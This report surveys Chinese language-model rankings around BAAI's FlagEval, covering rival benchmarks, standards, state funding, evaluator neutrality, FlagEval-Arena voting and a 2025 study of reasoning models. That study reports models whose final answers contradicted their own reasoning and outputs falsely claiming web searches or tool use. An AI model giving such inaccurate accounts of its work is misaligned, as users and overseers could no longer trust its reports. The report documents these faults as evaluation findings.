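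## The evaluation's role among Chinese rankings, standards and state programmes

When BAAI published its 2024 results, several other Chinese institutions were already ranking language models.

### Why Chinese institutions ran their own tests

Chinese companies were releasing models faster than buyers could try them. They had released more than 100 in a year, according to *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Le cited a government figure of around 200 in *Baidu and Zhipu AI’s large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*.

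Foreign rankings were of limited help. On LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best known of them, users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Zheng and colleagues, who built FlagEval-Arena at BAAI, objected that LM Arena was known mainly in English-language settings and that its users came largely from the technical community. They had an interest in criticising a rival platform, and LM Arena does have a separate ranking for Chinese. But its overall ranking is still little guide to how a model handles a Chinese office worker's letter. OpenAI's services were also officially unavailable in China, so many buyers mainly needed to know which domestic model was best.

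The evaluators also claimed to meet a demand for trusted comparisons. Tsinghua University said that its ranking, SuperBench, would "provide objective and scientific evaluation criteria" for the growing number of models. Jiang, Li and Miao wrote *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* to help users understand and choose models. These are the evaluators' own reasons, but companies' eagerness to advertise good ranks suggests that customers paid attention.

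### Three rankings from early 2024

The Shanghai AI Laboratory released OpenCompass 2.0, an open-source evaluation system, on 30 January 2024. GPT-4 Turbo led with 61.8 points out of 100, and models from Zhipu AI, Alibaba and Baidu scored just below it. *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024) quoted a scientist at the laboratory who warned that the small gap did not mean the models were equally capable. The Chinese models were close to GPT-4 Turbo on knowledge and language but well behind on reasoning.

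Tsinghua ran SuperBench with the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory, testing 14 models. Foreign models such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 led in several abilities, including understanding meaning, writing code and following instructions. Chinese models did better on Chinese text.

In April, university researchers ran SuperCLUE, which tested 32 models on 2,194 questions. The roughly 70,000 answers were far too many for a small team to mark by hand, so the researchers had four AI models, including GPT-4 Turbo, score them from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo finished more than 4 points ahead of both ERNIE 4.0 and Baichuan3. Meta's Llama 3 led the open-weight models, though some Chinese open-weight models beat Google's Gemma and Meta's older Llama 2.

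| Ranking | Organiser | Models | Leader | Leading Chinese models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass 2.0, January | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unconfirmed | GPT-4 Turbo | GLM-4, Qwen-Max, ERNIE 4.0 |
| SuperBench, early 2024 | Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun Laboratory | 14 | GPT-4 and Claude 3 in several abilities | ERNIE 4.0, GLM-4 |
| SuperCLUE, April | University researchers | 32 | GPT-4 Turbo | ERNIE 4.0, Baichuan3 |
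| FlagEval objective, June | BAAI | Unconfirmed | GPT-4 | Doubao-Pro, ERNIE 4.0, Baichuan3 |

An OpenAI model is at or near the top of all four rankings, and ERNIE 4.0 is among the best Chinese models in each. This agreement is more informative than any single score, because the organisers chose their questions separately.

The gap between the best foreign and Chinese models ranges from more than 4 points on SuperCLUE to almost nothing on FlagEval. The tests were different, and Doubao-Pro came out only in May, after the other three rankings, so the change in the gap is not a reliable measure of two months of Chinese progress.

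### Why the leaders differ

OpenCompass had a different leader by June. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B came first in the gaokao trial that Liu covered, scoring 303 out of 420, ahead of GPT-4o. The laboratory had switched to three school exam papers and had human examiners mark them without knowing that AI models had written the answers, and either change could have altered the ranking.

How a Chinese model compares with GPT-4 can depend on which version of GPT-4 is tested. *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, a Taiwanese technology article, reports that the Chinese company SenseTime announced a SuperCLUE score of 80.03 for its new model, SenseChat V5, compared with 79.13 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 that people used on OpenAI's website scored 75.32. The gap between the two GPT-4 entries was 3.81 points, more than four times SenseChat's lead over GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison did not include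 a newer GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had released by then.

AI judges are also a problem when they mark their own answers. If GPT-4 Turbo gave itself 0.2 points too many on SuperCLUE's five-point scale, and the team weighted the four judges equally, its average would rise by 0.05, or about 1 point out of 100. That is more than the gap between SenseChat and GPT-4 Turbo, although the bias would have hidden part of SenseChat's lead.

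SuperCLUE's team manually reviewed its judges' marks on 100 randomly chosen questions and found an average reliability of 93.8%. SuperCLUE's scores also correlated strongly with Chatbot Arena's. This is good evidence that the judges could tell strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't establish the order of two models a point apart.

### Standards and international work

BAAI also tried to influence how others test models. It led the creation of the P3419 working group on evaluating large models at the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards. It released several leaderboards with Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models and data. It also worked with IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, to contribute test data and models to the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing. All three claims come from Synced's coverage of the 2024 conference,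 which reads much like a press release. What BAAI contributed, and whether anyone used it, is unconfirmed.

The work with Hugging Face is the most clearly documented in public. Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* describes FlagEval Debate, a leaderboard on which models argue against one another in Chinese, English, Korean or Arabic. BAAI reasoned that direct debate exposes differences in logic and argument that separate answers can hide. Another leaderboard, BAAI's *FlagEval-Embodied Verse*, ranks "embodied" models, meant for robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

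China has since adopted a national standard for evaluating large AI models. 国家标准化管理委员会's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025) covers metrics for understanding and generation, as well as test methods and data sets. It took effect on 28 February 2025, too late to apply to the 2024 evaluation. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45288.2, marks it as a recommended standard, so evaluators don't have to follow it. Whether BAAI helped draft it is unconfirmed.

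### State funding and legal approval

The state wanted common tests for the models it funded, as a science ministry document from August 2022 shows. *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (科技部, 2022) invited applications for a national AI programme with a budget of 472 million yuan. One task, on foundation models, offered one-year grants for up to eight projects. Grant holders had to take part in tests on a platform that the programme designated, and the results would weigh heavily in the final assessment and in decisions on which projects would get further funding. The ministry also expected their models to reach an internationally leading level on recognised benchmarks.

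The document doesn't name the platform. FlagEval, which went online ten months later, would have suited the purpose, but that isn't evidence that the ministry chose it.

The evidence of state funding is firmer for FlagEval's later work. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge grant 2022ZD0116306 from the National Science and Technology Major Project for FlagEval-Arena. The year in the grant number fits the 2022 call, but they don't say which task the grant belonged to. It is unconfirmed whether the same grant paid for the 2024 rankings or whether the industry ministry provided any support.

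Beijing's science commission supports another part of BAAI's software, FlagOS, a system for running models on different chips. The commission's *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单* lists company projects using FlagOS that are proposed for support, but these are not grants for FlagEval.

A FlagEval rank also has no legal force. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules mainly cover unlawful content and data handling. A FlagEval rank is therefore neither required for a public launch nor enough to permit one. BAAI has since released a separate safety platform, FlagSafe, with several universities and research institutes (taibo.cn, *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released*, 2026).

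### Is BAAI neutral?

BAAI presents itself as a neutral non-profit, and it has no shareholders who gain when a particular company ranks well. But it competes with some of the developers it ranks. At the conference in June 2024, it promoted a 52-billion-parameter model it had built with China Telecom as the strongest open-weight model in Chinese, ahead of much larger ones from Meta and Alibaba. It based this claim on a measure of how well a model predicts text, not on FlagEval.

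BAAI also has ties to companies whose models it tests. Its BGE models, which help other AI systems find relevant documents, were available through the cloud services of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Microsoft, among others. ByteDance was thus distributing BAAI's work while ByteDance's own model was near the top of BAAI's ranking. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but a reader can't rule it out from the published results.

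BAAI's main safeguards were its private questions and its university partners. 重庆晚报 (2024), the newspaper that carried 万's article, credited the private test sets with protecting quality and fairness. Private questions guard against contamination but do less about BAAI's conflict of interest, because its model builders work in the same institution as the people who hold the questions. University partners help more if they can check the marking themselves, but it is unconfirmed whether BAAI's partners could.

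No BAAI model appears among the top five closed models in the June results, but this offers little reassurance because BAAI had released its 52-billion-parameter model as open-weight, making it ineligible for that list. A better safeguard would be to leave BAAI's own models out of the ranking or have an outside group test them.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who controls its infrastructure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, offers a useful criterion, which is whether infrastructure suppliers could stop an evaluator from choosing its tests, running them, publishing the results or continuing the work. BAAI chose its own questions and published on its own platform. It was less independent in running and continuing the tests, because it needed access to closed models and OpenAI did not officially serve China. How BAAI accessed GPT-4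 in 2024 is unconfirmed.

Other Chinese evaluators had similar conflicts of interest. The Shanghai AI Laboratory included its own model in the gaokao trial, and ChinAI credited GLM-4, one of the two best Chinese models in Tsinghua's SuperBench, to Tsinghua as well as Zhipu. BAAI's position was therefore ordinary for the field, so it is worth checking a result against rankings by organisers with different interests.

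Even a perfectly neutral evaluator can't stop companies from advertising flattering results, as SenseTime did with its narrow win on SuperCLUE.

### FlagEval-Arena

In late September 2024, BAAI opened FlagEval-Arena, a platform where the public judges AI models. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and then the models' names appear. The platform blocks answers that reveal a model's identity. BAAI also watches for unusual voting and limits the number of models from one organisation, which makes the ranking harder to manipulate.

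By the time Zheng and colleagues described the platform in 2025, it had collected tens of thousands of valid votes. They turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. On the scale that such rankings usually use, the chance that model A beats model B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400))

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two scores. In March 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini led the text ranking with 1,149 points, followed by Doubao-Pro with 1,135. The formula gives o1-mini a 52% chance of winning a vote against Doubao-Pro, which is close to a coin toss. Against GPT-4o, which had 1,070 points and came ninth, its chance was 61%. Six of the top ten models were Chinese.

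Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, among the strongest in English, did not make the top group. This result differs from LM Arena's overall ranking but matches its ranking for Chinese, so the use of Chinese probably explains more of the difference than anything specific to BAAI's platform.

The users also had different needs from those of an AI expert. In a sample of about 2,000 prompts, 68% sought information, 13% asked for writing, 8% concerned programming and under 2% were standard mathematics problems. Most leading models can answer an everyday question acceptably, so the votes may depend on presentation. Long answers and bold type correlated more strongly with winning votes than on LM Arena. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the scores moved closer together and o1-mini fell from joint first to joint third. They cautioned that well-formatted answers may also have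 better content.

Users declared a tie in 15% of votes, compared with 36% in a sample from LM Arena. Zheng and colleagues mostly attributed the lower rate to their voting buttons, which let people express a slight preference. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did badly because users preferred quick replies. BAAI later added a separate mode for these models, meant for users willing to wait.

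The image results show how much the choice of judges can matter. In BAAI's public vote, Kuaishou's Kolors came first and Tencent's Hunyuan-Image came last of the six models listed. BAAI's trained judges had put Hunyuan-Image first and Kolors fourth in the ranking published in *FlagEvalMM*. Other differences may also have contributed, since the judges scored pictures made from English prompts while most Arena users worked in Chinese, and the versions of Hunyuan-Image may have differed.

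A new version changed the leader in the video ranking. Kling 1.5 came first with 1,174 points, while Kling 1.0 came tenth with 969. By the same formula, Kling 1.5 would win about 76% of votes against Kling 1.0.

### The 2025 report on reasoning models

BAAI returned to questions with checkable answers in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), its study of reasoning models. The FlagEval team wrote new questions or collected recent ones to reduce contamination, ran each question four times and published error bars. It also released its evaluation data and ROME, its set of visual questions, so outsiders could check much more than they could with the private questions of 2024.

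The drawback was the test's small size. One part had only 41 university-level questions, so the score of a model that got half of them right would have a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. Running the test four times averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't make up for having few questions. The team warned that many of its error bars were wide.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models did best on text, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slight lead on visual questions. Extra reasoning helped with difficult text problems but brought no notable gain on visual ones. The team also used an AI model to examine the written reasoning and found two faults that a ranking based on final answers alone would miss. In some cases a model's final answer differed from the conclusion in its reasoning. Outputs from many leading models also included claims of having searched the web or used a tool,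 although the models had access to neither.

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the team found that it solved most of the text problems. Some had been online for months by then, so the model may have seen them in training, but it also did well on a newer set of prompts. The team decided to stop updating the text part and was pessimistic about the remaining value of affordable tests that software can mark, which its 2024 language ranking had relied on heavily.

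### The Chinese–foreign comparison since 2025

Chinese models had caught up on some Chinese-language tests by August 2025. *AI Reasoning and on Chinese Tasks Takes Centre Stage* (2025), from HKU Business School in Hong Kong, tested 36 models in Chinese, mostly on original or carefully adapted questions. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, in its reasoning mode, came first with 93 points, ahead of GPT-5 with 91.5 and OpenAI's o3 with 91.

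| Model | Basic logic | Reasoning in context | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 95 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 94 | 89 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 97 | 85 | 91 |

The overall score is the plain average of the basic logic and contextual scores. Doubao beat GPT-5 on both, so changing their weights would not reverse that order. OpenAI's o3 would overtake Doubao only if basic logic made up more than three-quarters of the total. But within the contextual half, GPT-5 led Doubao 98 to 92 on academic subjects and trailed it 88 to 97 on common sense, so a test with more academic questions could have put GPT-5 ahead.

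The same Hong Kong laboratory got a different result when it tested reasoning with text and images together. Jiang, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5 in its reasoning mode 91% and Doubao 85% in *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*. In the full Chinese report, which also covers olympiad problems, 蒋 and colleagues concluded that American models led overall in advanced reasoning. Both Hong Kong tests predate Gemini 3 Pro, which came first in the laboratory's 2026 test of image understanding.
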